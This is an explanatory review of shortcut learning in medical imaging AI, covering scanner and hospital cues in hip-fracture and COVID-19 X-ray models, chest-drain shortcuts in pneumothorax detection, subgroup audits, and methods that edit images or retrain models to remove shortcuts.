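The model's performance fell to chance when the patients with and without fractures had the same scanner and the same kind of order. A model that detects broken bone should still be able to tell these patients apart. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

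But it was a weak model to begin with. The researchers wanted to compare many models quickly, so they shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, processed it with a network trained on everyday photographs, and reduced the result to ten numbers. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. Thin fracture lines were unlikely to remain detectable after this processing. The experiment shows how well a model can do using circumstances alone, but it is a poor guide to how a carefully built fracture detector would perform.

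Badgeley and colleagues also repeated the matching on results from a model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUROC, by contrast, was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. The Adelaide model first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and its developers had trained it on more images, a larger share of which showed fractures. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less strict, but it shows that matching does not always lower a good model's AUROC.

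Later work by the Adelaide researchers on a hip fracture model found other faults. The model's AUROC remained high, at 0.98, on images from Stanford, but its threshold gave a different balance of errors there. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) reports that the model detected 95.5% of fractures, slightly more than the best radiologist, but missed an extremely obvious one and made a cluster of errors in patients with abnormal bones, as in Paget's disease. The researchers discovered these faults only by examining the model's errors.

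A model that infers a fracture from circumstances may still predict well. Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether this matters depends on who uses the output. A radiologist already knows that the patient is 80 and has fallen, and may count those facts twice if the image score partly encodes them. The researchers imitated this with a simple rule that treated the image score and the patient's traits as independent evidence. The rule had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, and a formula only roughly imitates a radiologist, but the rule did count the shared information twice.

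### COVID-19 images from separate sources

The prevalence of pneumonia differed almost thirtyfold between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Some early COVID-19 datasets were more extreme, with every positive image from one source and every negative image from another. A model can get a perfect AUROC on such a dataset just by recognizing the source of each image.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on data assembled in this way. The Allen School, their department at the University of Washington, reports that the networks did well on withheld images from the same dataset but that their accuracy fell by half on an external one. The researchers' *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, emphasized left–right tokens, image corners and the diaphragm as well as, or instead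 of, the lungs. COVID-Net, one of the published models that prompted the study, had reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care.

The researchers expected fewer problems with a second dataset because its images all came from a single region. But networks trained on it lost a similar amount of performance on outside images, so drawing both groups from one region was evidently not enough to prevent the loss.

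In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied differences in sharpness and contrast, which cropping can't remove because they affect the whole picture, including the lungs. Both vary with the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing. The researchers took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings, altered the sharpness of a random half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. They trained a second network in the same way for contrast, and used no COVID-19 labels for either.

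Before using these networks as detectors, Zhang and colleagues tested them on images from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The networks could barely distinguish the two groups, as they should, but separated them perfectly after the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one group's images. On COVIDx, a public collection assembled for COVID-19 models, the sharpness detector distinguished positive from negative images with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with an AUROC of 0.81. On three other collections, both detectors had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

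A COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on that collection's own test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three others. A model trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUROC of 0.78 on its own collection's test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the others. Anyone choosing by the internal score would have picked the model that did worse on other collections. The two training sets differed in more than sharpness and contrast, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap these two features caused.

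Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, removed the anatomy from every image by shuffling its pixels, which leaves only the overall distribution of brightness. A COVID-19 model trained on shuffled images still had an AUROC of 0.80. The ordinary model had 0.99 on internal data and 0.64 on external data. To predict the external score, the researchers suggest subtracting the shuffled model's advantage over chance from the internal score, which here gives 0.99 − 0.30, or about 0.7. For one set of heart tracings, the prediction was much too low, at 0.52 when the true figure was 0.70. The method treats all brightness information as a shortcut, although disease can also make a lung look whiter.

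### What a test at another hospital can establish

Models often perform worse at new hospitals. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% lost more than 10% of their performance. Shortcuts do not explain all of these drops, since outpatients with mild pneumonia are harder to diagnose than inpatients with severe pneumonia, even for a model that uses only the lung area of the image.

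Label errors can also make a model appear to perform worse at another hospital. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four public collections and found that they performed substantially worse on the others. Beam direction did not explain the drop, because they had kept only back-to-front images. But two radiologists who reviewed a sample from two of the collections disagreed with many of the labels. In one example, the labeling software recorded pneumonia from a report that had ruled it out. If the software at two hospitals makes different mistakes, a model that has learned the first hospital's mistakes will appear to fail at the second, even if scanners and tokens play no part.

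A model's performance can drop even on new data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a COVID-19 model on a second dataset from the institution that had supplied its training images, and the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The second dataset covered eleven more months of the pandemic, so the patients, their treatment and the scanning routine may all have changed.

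Researchers can get better evidence by changing the suspected shortcut while keeping the same hospitals, as Zech and colleagues did with prevalence. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that a pneumonia model performed better at an outside hospital after training that discouraged it from using the direction of the X-ray beam. That improvement would be hard to explain if differences between the patients had caused the model's entire drop in performance at the outside hospital.

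A model's scores can also rise at a new hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH images. The first network's average AUROC on the findings shared with each new site fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The Hanoi labels came from a consensus of five radiologists, and the researchers think these cleaner labels explain the rise. If so, better labels at a new hospital could hide the drop in performance caused by a shortcut that no longer works there.

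The Stanford result also shows that a model's sensitivity can fall sharply while its AUROC holds steady. At the threshold chosen on NIH data, the first network's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to 0.8%. It still ranked patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82, but a hospital that relied on its flags would have missed nearly every case.

Saliency maps do not reliably show whether a model used a shortcut for an individual patient. Chapagai and colleagues compared the maps' brightest points with regions that radiologists had outlined at Stanford. The first network's brightest point fell inside the region for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points marked by radiologists. A measure of how much the map concentrated on the chest added little to the model's confidence as a way to identify wrong predictions. The corner tokens in the COVID-19 maps are a good reason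 to suspect a shortcut, especially alongside a sharp drop in performance on outside data, but a map centered on the lungs is a much weaker reason to trust a model.

A model can also pass an external test because the shortcut works at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded this from their COVID-19 work, and Zech and colleagues had raised the same possibility three years earlier. At most hospitals, sicker patients are more likely to have portable X-rays and chest drains. A pneumonia model that gives portable images a higher score could therefore keep its AUROC across hospitals while relying on staff's earlier judgment of how sick the patient was.

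*Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* tests a COVID-19 model at an independent institution but leaves this possibility open, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers did not hide markers, borders or areas outside the lungs to see whether the predictions changed. Matching patients within a hospital addresses the question more directly, because it compares people whom staff handled in the same way. But matching can only balance recorded factors, and Mount Sinai's records did not include how worried the doctor was.

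## Subgroup audits and the chest-drain problem

A pneumothorax can become an emergency, because the trapped air collapses the lung and can disturb the circulation. Treatment depends on somebody reading the X-ray in time, but X-rays may wait in long queues, as Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) note in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) found in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* that reports on X-rays with a pneumothorax took 90 minutes on average at a Munich hospital, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. A model that moved these X-rays to the front of the queue could save much of that time.

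A pneumothorax alert would benefit only patients whose pneumothorax nobody has found yet. If the X-ray shows a chest drain, a doctor has usually made the diagnosis and started treatment, so an alert adds little. These X-rays are also easier for a model to classify, because a drain is a distinct tube with sharp edges, whereas the pneumothorax itself may appear only as a thin line at the edge of the lung. Hospital archives contain many X-rays taken after treatment, so the drain predicts the label well.

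### How a good average hides the failure

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a pneumothorax. Some of the other patients also have drains, for example to remove fluid.

| X-rays | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 810 | 45 | 6% |

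The model has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 90%, yet it misses 14 of the 20 untreated patients. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would raise about 60 alerts on 1,000 X-rays with 20 pneumothoraces. Only 6 of those alerts would be correct, so the PPV would fall from 48% to 10%. A rule that flagged every drain, without using any information from the lungs, would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on the test set, the same as the culture order on the invented ward.

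In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) argue that the labels in medical datasets are too coarse. "Lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumor that look different and have different consequences for patients, just as "pneumothorax" covers treated and untreated patients. Average performance mostly reflects the largest subgroup, so it can hide failures in smaller ones. Since serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones, these failures may affect the patients whom errors would harm most.

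Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' main example was a public copy of CheXNet, a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labeled the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set for drains and found them in 80%. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

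These figures don't quite fit together. If the researchers compared both subgroups with the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC must be the weighted average, which is 0.91 when 80% of pneumothorax cases have drains. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would fit a share of about 60%. Other labels of NIH images do give lower shares, with 63% in the test set that Pedersen and colleagues used for their MedCLIP audit and under half in a random sample that Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used in *Slicing Through Bias*. The paper that reported the 0.87 AUROC also gives a PPV of 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without, but the smaller number of undrained cases could explain most of that gap. With a quarter as many undrained cases and the same number of false positives, the PPV would fall to about 0.69 even if the model detected both groups equally well, so the difference in AUROC is better evidence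 that it detects undrained cases less well.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, with a model trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. Two data science students learned to recognize drains and labeled the Stanford images. Each test used 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. These are the AUROCs after training on 24,000 images:

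| Test images | Half of the pneumothoraces drained | All drained | None drained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| NIH | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

The gap was almost twice as large at the outside hospital. Someone who tested the model only on drained NIH patients would get 0.811 and conclude that it performed as well there as at Stanford. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised nearly every score but narrowed the NIH gap only from 0.171 to 0.156.

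### Three ways to find a failing subgroup

An auditor can list the subgroups in advance. Experts decide which kinds of patient matter, label the test images accordingly and calculate the model's performance in each group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for 643 hip fractures from Adelaide. The model's sensitivity was 98.1% overall, but 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures. The training images need no new labels, but an expert still has to go through the whole test set. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* adds that subgroup performance is an important part of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, so test sets need the information that identifies each subgroup. The method misses any subgroup that the experts did not think of,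 and a new treatment can make the list out of date.

Reviewing the errors takes less work, because a clinician looks through the false positives and false negatives for a pattern and then labels only the suspected subgroup to check it. Chest drains were found this way, although nobody had listed them beforehand. But a reviewer may miss a rare subgroup that accounts for only two or three of the errors, and can't see a difference in scanner noise.

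In automatic discovery, a clustering algorithm groups images that the network represents similarly internally, and the auditor compares the groups' error rates. A person then has to work out what the images in the worst group have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the NIH pneumothorax images. Only 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group. The same method failed on a collection of bone X-rays because the high-error and low-error groups contained nearly equal shares of images with metal implants.

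Olesen and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method and again found the chest-drain shortcut. They also found that models of atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, may use heart-monitor wires as a shortcut. They took 100 images from each of four groups, the worst- and best-predicted patients with and without atelectasis, and labeled them for wires. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the worst-predicted group and 10% of the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the worst-predicted group and 99% of the best. A model that uses wires as a sign of disease would produce this pattern, and finding it took 400 labels instead of many thousands. However, the researchers were not radiologists and did not test whether removing the wires changed the predictions.

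In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested automatic discovery on a known failure. They deliberately trained pneumothorax models to associate medical devices with the absence of disease, then checked whether clustering would find the patients this harmed. On average, 57% of the ten most typical images in the best group came from the affected patients, or 64% when the clustering also used information about the scan. Those patients already accounted for 47% of all misclassified images, so clustering was only modestly better than reading through the errors. The researchers also picked the best of up to five groups by checking against the known answer, which a real auditor cannot do.

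Clustering also depends on which differences the representation preserves. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that networks learn to discard variation that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the irregularity that causes a failure may be missing from the representation. They instead group images by how much fine and coarse detail each contains. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Metadata* that clinicians may be unable to tell from automatically discovered groups what failed or why. Their method estimates named properties of each image, such as its quality or the patient's age group, and audits by those. Someone must choose the properties, so the audit, like one based on a list of subgroups, can miss failures related to a property nobody chose.

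### Harder to see, or missing the cue?

Poor performance on undrained patients does not prove that a model uses drains. Doctors may monitor a small pneumothorax without draining it, so the undrained cases may be the hardest to see. The subtle hip fractures show that difficulty alone can create a performance gap.

Faulty labels can widen the performance gap between images with and without chest drains. Kale and Bajwa (2026) point out in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* that some NIH images labeled as pneumothorax show a drain after the air has gone. A model that examined the lungs correctly would be marked wrong on those images, and it could match the label only by relying on the drain.

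Rueckel and colleagues designed a test that largely separates how hard a pneumothorax is to detect from the model's reliance on drains. They collected 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs and labeled each for the presence of tubes and the size of any pneumothorax. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 40% of the drained cases and 41% of the undrained ones were under a centimeter, so size was nearly unrelated to treatment. Yet an intermediate version of their model had an AUROC of 0.767 for drained cases and 0.601 for undrained ones.

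They then changed the comparison group. The model did no better than chance at distinguishing patients with undrained pneumothoraces from patients with a tube but no pneumothorax, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. When the pneumothorax patients had tubes and the comparison patients did not, its AUROC reached 0.856. A faint lung edge cannot explain why tubes in the comparison patients affected performance so much. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* also reports that CheXNet did poorly on undrained pneumothoraces of every size.

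False positives provide another check, because how hard a pneumothorax is to see can't affect the results for patients who don't have one. Olesen and colleagues found that their models gave higher scores to X-rays with drains even when there was no pneumothorax. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) calculated that 16% of a model's false positives would show drains if drains played no role. The actual share was 40% before they retrained the model to rely less on drains.

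Models can also detect pneumothorax in patients without drains. The final version of Rueckel and colleagues' model, whose training images included outlines of the lung edge, had an AUROC of 0.831 without drains and 0.892 with them. The effect of drains was no longer statistically significant for one-sided pneumothoraces larger than a centimeter. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, report comparable performance with and without tubes for a model that first locates the lungs and then examines the most suspicious patches. The model also identified real cases that had been missed. Some of the gap in the NIH data may still exist because undrained cases are harder to detect, but the drain itself clearly accounts for a good part of what these models learned.

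### Audits of large imaging models

Newer models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. CLIP-type models learn to represent an image and its matching text similarly, and can then diagnose by comparing an X-ray with a short phrase. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five did better when all the pneumothorax patients had drains than when none did. The exception, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than chance in a separate test, so its performance could not fall much further.

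Pedersen and colleagues audited one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 *linear probes*, simple classifiers that each predict the diagnosis from the network's internal numbers at one depth. They trained the probes on 69,625 NIH images and tested them on 25,596, 2,665 of which showed a pneumothorax. The final probe had an AUROC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without.

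That gap of 0.028 is not comparable to the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, because Pedersen and colleagues sorted the patients without a pneumothorax by drain, as well as those with one. Within each group, either everyone has a drain or nobody does, so a model gains nothing from using drains. Even a model that relies heavily on them would probably show a small gap.

The drain labels were also unreliable. People had labeled the pneumothorax images, but the researchers used an automatic detector for the other images, and it marked 46% of them as having drains. Radiologists in Munich found tubes in only 13% of comparable patients, even though everyone in that hospital's sample was X-rayed lying down. The detector also missed drains. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that were labeled "no drain".

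Pedersen and colleagues used intermediate probes to see where in the network a prediction forms, measuring confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks and then rose, most for patients with a pneumothorax. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, a small mark in one place had caused a similar late rise, while noise across the whole image had caused an early one. The researchers therefore see the late rise as a sign of a drain shortcut. But a pneumothorax is also a local feature, so a model that detected the lung edge might produce the same curve. The final probe was overconfident for patients with and without drains, though slightly less so for those with drains.

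Their results on PadChest, a Spanish collection, are more suggestive. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.801 on images from one manufacturer's machines, 0.852 on images from another's, and 0.875 on both together. As with Zech and colleagues' pooled hospitals, the combined score is higher than either separate one, which suggests that the model gained from recognizing the source of an image. However, the first manufacturer's machines produced 78 of the 82 images with a pneumothorax, and the other 4 are too few for a reliable estimate of the second AUROC.

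Kale and Bajwa found a different failure in models that give written answers to questions about images. They asked five such models whether a pneumothorax was present in 432 NIH X-rays with the condition and 432 without. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" every time, often with a fluent description of healthy lungs. Both also missed all 432 cases in a second collection, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. Drains cannot be the explanation, because Qwen2.5-VL reported a drain in 53% of a sample of the NIH cases and still answered "no" for pneumothorax. A simple classifier could detect the condition from the two models' internal states, so those states contained some of the information even though the answers did not reflect it. An audit that only compared detection rates between patients with and without drains would find no gap, since both models detect no cases in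 either group.

These two models averaged 53% and 52% accuracy over seven findings, hardly above chance, so their averages were already a warning. MedGemma is a better example of a misleading average, because it was the most accurate of the five at 70% but detected only 38% of the pneumothoraces.

### Small groups and missing labels

In the invented hospital, the model detected 6 of 20 undrained cases, a sensitivity of 30%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 54%. Halving its width would take about four times as many patients. Combining attributes leaves even fewer patients in each group, because six yes-or-no attributes define 64 groups. Li and colleagues examine one attribute at a time for this reason, so they can miss a failure confined to, say, older women with portable X-rays.

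An auditor who checks many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. If a model works equally well in every group and the auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Clustering raises the risk because it searches for bad groups. The remedy is to define the groups on one set of patients and measure performance on another, or to compare the groups with random ones. Halimi and colleagues drew random groups with the same sizes and the same shares of disease as their clusters. The AUROC varied more across the clusters than across the random groups, in some tests nearly twice as much.

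In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) clustered chest X-rays into 15 groups. The model's accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Groups based on 20 recorded attributes, such as age and sex, showed no such failures. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the test set had 22,281 images. But the clustering relied partly on the model's own predictions, so a group with low accuracy may consist mainly of images about which the model was unsure. The study also clustered skin lesions, and one group had 721 harmless lesions, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5%. The model had evidently called almost all of them malignant, and that prediction may be the main thing they had in common.

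Labeling the suspected shortcut is often the most laborious part of an audit, and automatic labeling introduces errors. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a drain detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, then kept only images that the detector classified most confidently. This reduces labeling errors but may exclude faint or partly hidden drains from the audit.

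### Sex, age and race

Demographic cues are unusual because the shortcut can be the same thing as the subgroup. Suppose a model detects sex from an X-ray and adds the same amount to every man's score, because more men in the training data had the disease. The ranking within each sex does not change, so the AUROC within each sex stays the same. But at the alert threshold, the model flags more healthy men and misses more sick women. An audit by sex therefore has to compare sensitivity and false-positive rates as well as the AUROC.

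Large models do represent these traits. Sourget and colleagues could predict sex from the internal representations of the six CLIP-type models with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97, age with 0.77 to 0.84, and race with 0.67 to 0.80. They caution that this does not show that the models use the traits for diagnosis.

A performance gap between men and women can also come from differences in care. In the Stanford images that Olesen and colleagues studied, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so a model that relies on drains will raise more false alarms among men. Olesen and colleagues reproduced an unexplained performance gap that earlier researchers had found between men and women, but it was no longer significant when they tested on men and women with equal shares of drains. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*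 similarly accounts for the relationships among race, age, breast density and type of abnormality in mammograms. After this adjustment, race was not significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but the model still missed more of those that appear only as a distortion of the breast tissue.

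## Experiments that alter images or retrain models to remove shortcuts

Audits compare different patients, and the disease may be easier to see in some than in others. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Researchers can edit a patient's X-ray and run the model again, or train the same network on datasets that differ in how strongly the shortcut is correlated with the disease.

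### Adding a disease to a normal X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adds signs of a disease to a real X-ray. The software mixes random noise into the image, then removes the noise with an image generator that follows a text prompt such as "left upper lobe mass". The generator was trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The noise leaves enough of the original image to preserve most of the patient's anatomy. If a model's pneumonia score rises after the software adds only a lung mass, the model is responding to something other than pneumonia.

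A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited images and found 93% of them realistic. They saw no real images for comparison, so that figure may be too high. For six of the eight findings tested, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images, and the researchers dropped the other two. The edits often added unrequested findings. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images meant to show edema and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show something else.

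Cooke and colleagues then tested four published models on normal X-rays and edited versions of them. They converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores for the whole collection. In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. Ark+, a *foundation model* (one trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks), was the least affected, but a lung mass still raised its scores by a median of 20 to 58 percentile points. The pneumonia and edema scores from Google's ElixrB rose by a median of 58 to 75 points.

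The unrequested findings probably explain only part of this. At most half of the images with an added lung mass also showed an enlarged heart, so a faultless model's median heart score would hardly change. Yet one model gave much higher scores for every finding after the software added a mass. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that editing may also leave traces that no reader can see, but traces alone would not explain why Ark+ reacted mainly to masses.

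The researchers also trained a new model on 65,315 NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones, and compared it with an existing model trained only on NIH images. On other NIH images, the new model had an AUROC of 0.96 for edema and 0.80 for pneumonia, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for the existing model. On the Spanish PadChest collection, the new model's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.11 higher for five findings and 0.01 lower for lung masses. Ark+, which was trained on far more real X-rays, still scored much higher there, with 0.88 for pneumonia against the new model's 0.69. The existing model was not the same network trained without the synthetic images, so some of the gain may come from other differences in training. The new model also tends to underestimate one finding when another is present, because each prompt for a synthetic image requested only one finding.

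### Encoding an attribute and using it

A model *encodes* an attribute if a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the model's internal features, as Sourget and colleagues' classifiers could for sex. The model does not necessarily *use* the attribute for the diagnosis, because its final layer can ignore it. The information might even help for a good reason. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, and a model that adjusts for this shadow could encode the patient's sex as a result.

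*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reports an experiment that separates encoding a patient's sex from relying on it. The researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, on 10,000 Stanford X-rays. In a biased training set, 99.5% of the images with an effusion came from women and 99.5% of those without one came from men. In a balanced set, the four combinations of sex and diagnosis were equally common. A standard network, ResNet50, encoded sex almost equally well after either kind of training, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.91. But the biased network's accuracy was about 26% in the worst of the four groups, and the balanced network did much better. In a second type of network, the bias strengthened the encoding, raising the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The strength of the encoding was therefore a poor guide to whether a network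 relied on sex.

Brown and colleagues (2023) proposed a more direct check in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Researchers train versions of a model that encode an attribute to different degrees, then see whether the performance gap between groups changes. Suppose a model's detection rate is 10 percentage points lower in young patients than in old ones. If the gap shrinks to 2 points as the encoding of age weakens, the model is probably using age as a shortcut, but if it stays at 10, the cause is probably something else. According to the paper on pixel-space localization, Brown and colleagues found that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this does not always make their predictions unfair. As Cooke and colleagues note, the test assumes that a shortcut makes a model less fair, so it could miss one that harms every group equally.

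### Locating the shortcut in the image

The same paper on localization introduces OSCAR, a method for finding which parts of an image a shortcut involves. It compares three networks: one suspected of using the shortcut, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute, here sex. For each network, OSCAR divides the saliency map of every test image into regions, ranks the regions by average influence and takes each region's median rank across the images.

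Each network now has one ranking of the regions. The researchers use the balanced network's ranking to predict the other two by linear regression, which leaves residuals e_T for the suspect network and e_S for the sex network. The main score is the correlation between them:

ρ = corr(e_T, e_S).

A ρ near 1 means that the suspect network differs from the balanced one by giving more weight to the regions that the sex network uses. For the heavily biased effusion networks, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.92. It fell toward zero as the share of training images that contradicted the shortcut rose from 0.5% to 40%. Because the researchers controlled that share, this trend is better evidence of shortcut use than a single suspicious map.

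OSCAR also maps how much each region contributes to ρ. In photographs of faces, where the researchers had tied hair color to gender, the map highlighted the lower face. Reducing the influence of such regions raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. On X-rays, where the contributions were spread across the image, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% in the other. A diffuse cue is probably hard to suppress without suppressing signs of disease.

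OSCAR depends on the quality of the saliency maps, and a correlation between regions cannot prove that two networks use the same feature within them. OSCAR also needs a balanced training set. A developer who has one could use the network trained on it instead, although balancing usually means discarding data.

### Hospitals in tissue slides

Laboratories differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and pathology models encode these differences strongly. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten models. The models' features predicted the medical center more accurately than they predicted the tissue source or the cancer type. Biological features outweighed center-specific ones in only one model, and only slightly. The study also traced errors by cancer classifiers built on these features to images of other cancer types from the same center,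 which is evidence that the classifiers used center-specific features.

The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* summarizes further results. Kömen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 99,392 image patches from 34 centers and found that several organized the patches more by center than by biology. When they deliberately linked center to diagnosis, greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors. Filiot and colleagues (2026) retrained whole models to be less sensitive to differences in how images were acquired, which raised the average score on Kömen and colleagues' robustness index from about 0.72 to 0.87, generally without harming performance on other tasks.

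Carloni and colleagues (2025) compared scans of the same tissue specimens from different machines and trained an extra component to represent those scans similarly. The coefficient of variation in predictions between scanners fell from 0.389 to 0.121, and the AUROC for predicting a mutation in the cancer gene EGFR rose from 0.738 to 0.768. According to the review, the evaluation used only one group of patients, so it does not establish that the gain would carry over to a new hospital.

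Zhang (2026) instead trained a component to prevent a second classifier from identifying the hospital. For a model called UNI, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for disease fell from 0.982 to 0.961. The drop in disease AUROC means that the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order more than doubled, from 1.8% to 3.9%. These figures alone cannot show whether the component removed information about the disease or whether recognizing the hospital had raised the original score.

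### How invariance can erase signs of disease

A model that is completely invariant to the hospital produces outputs that are statistically independent of it, which can prevent accurate diagnosis. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of NIH images were labeled as pneumonia. A perfect detector would flag exactly those shares, but an invariant one must flag the same share f at both hospitals. Its error rates are then at least |0.342 − f| at Mount Sinai and |0.012 − f| at NIH, which average at least 16.5% for any f.

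Some methods avoid this conflict by requiring invariance separately among patients with the disease and patients without it, which allows prevalence to differ between hospitals. But if one hospital's cases are more severe, even this weaker requirement pushes the model to discard signs of severity. The review's similar warning about scanners rests mostly on argument, and Carloni and colleagues' result shows that reducing scanner differences can also improve a prediction.

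### Separating disease features from shortcut features

*Feature disentanglement* keeps information about the shortcut but tries to confine it to a separate part of the network. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. They split a network's internal features into z₁, which predicts the disease, and z₂, which predicts the shortcut, and minimized

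L = L_class + λ D(z₁, z₂).

Here L_class is the average classification loss for the two predictions, D measures the statistical dependence between the two sets of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Müller and Berens tried three measures of dependence. They also tried adversarial training of the kind Zhang used, which hides the shortcut from a second classifier, and *rebalancing*, which shows the network the rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often.

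The medical tests used Stanford X-rays and retinal scans. In the X-rays, the disease was effusion and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In the retinal scans, the disease was deposits called drusen and the shortcut was an artificial image filter. Disease and shortcut matched in 95% of the training images, and the hardest test reversed that relationship.

| Method | AUROC, X-rays, no link | AUROC, X-rays, link reversed | AUROC, retina, link reversed | Accuracy of reading sex from the disease features |
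|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

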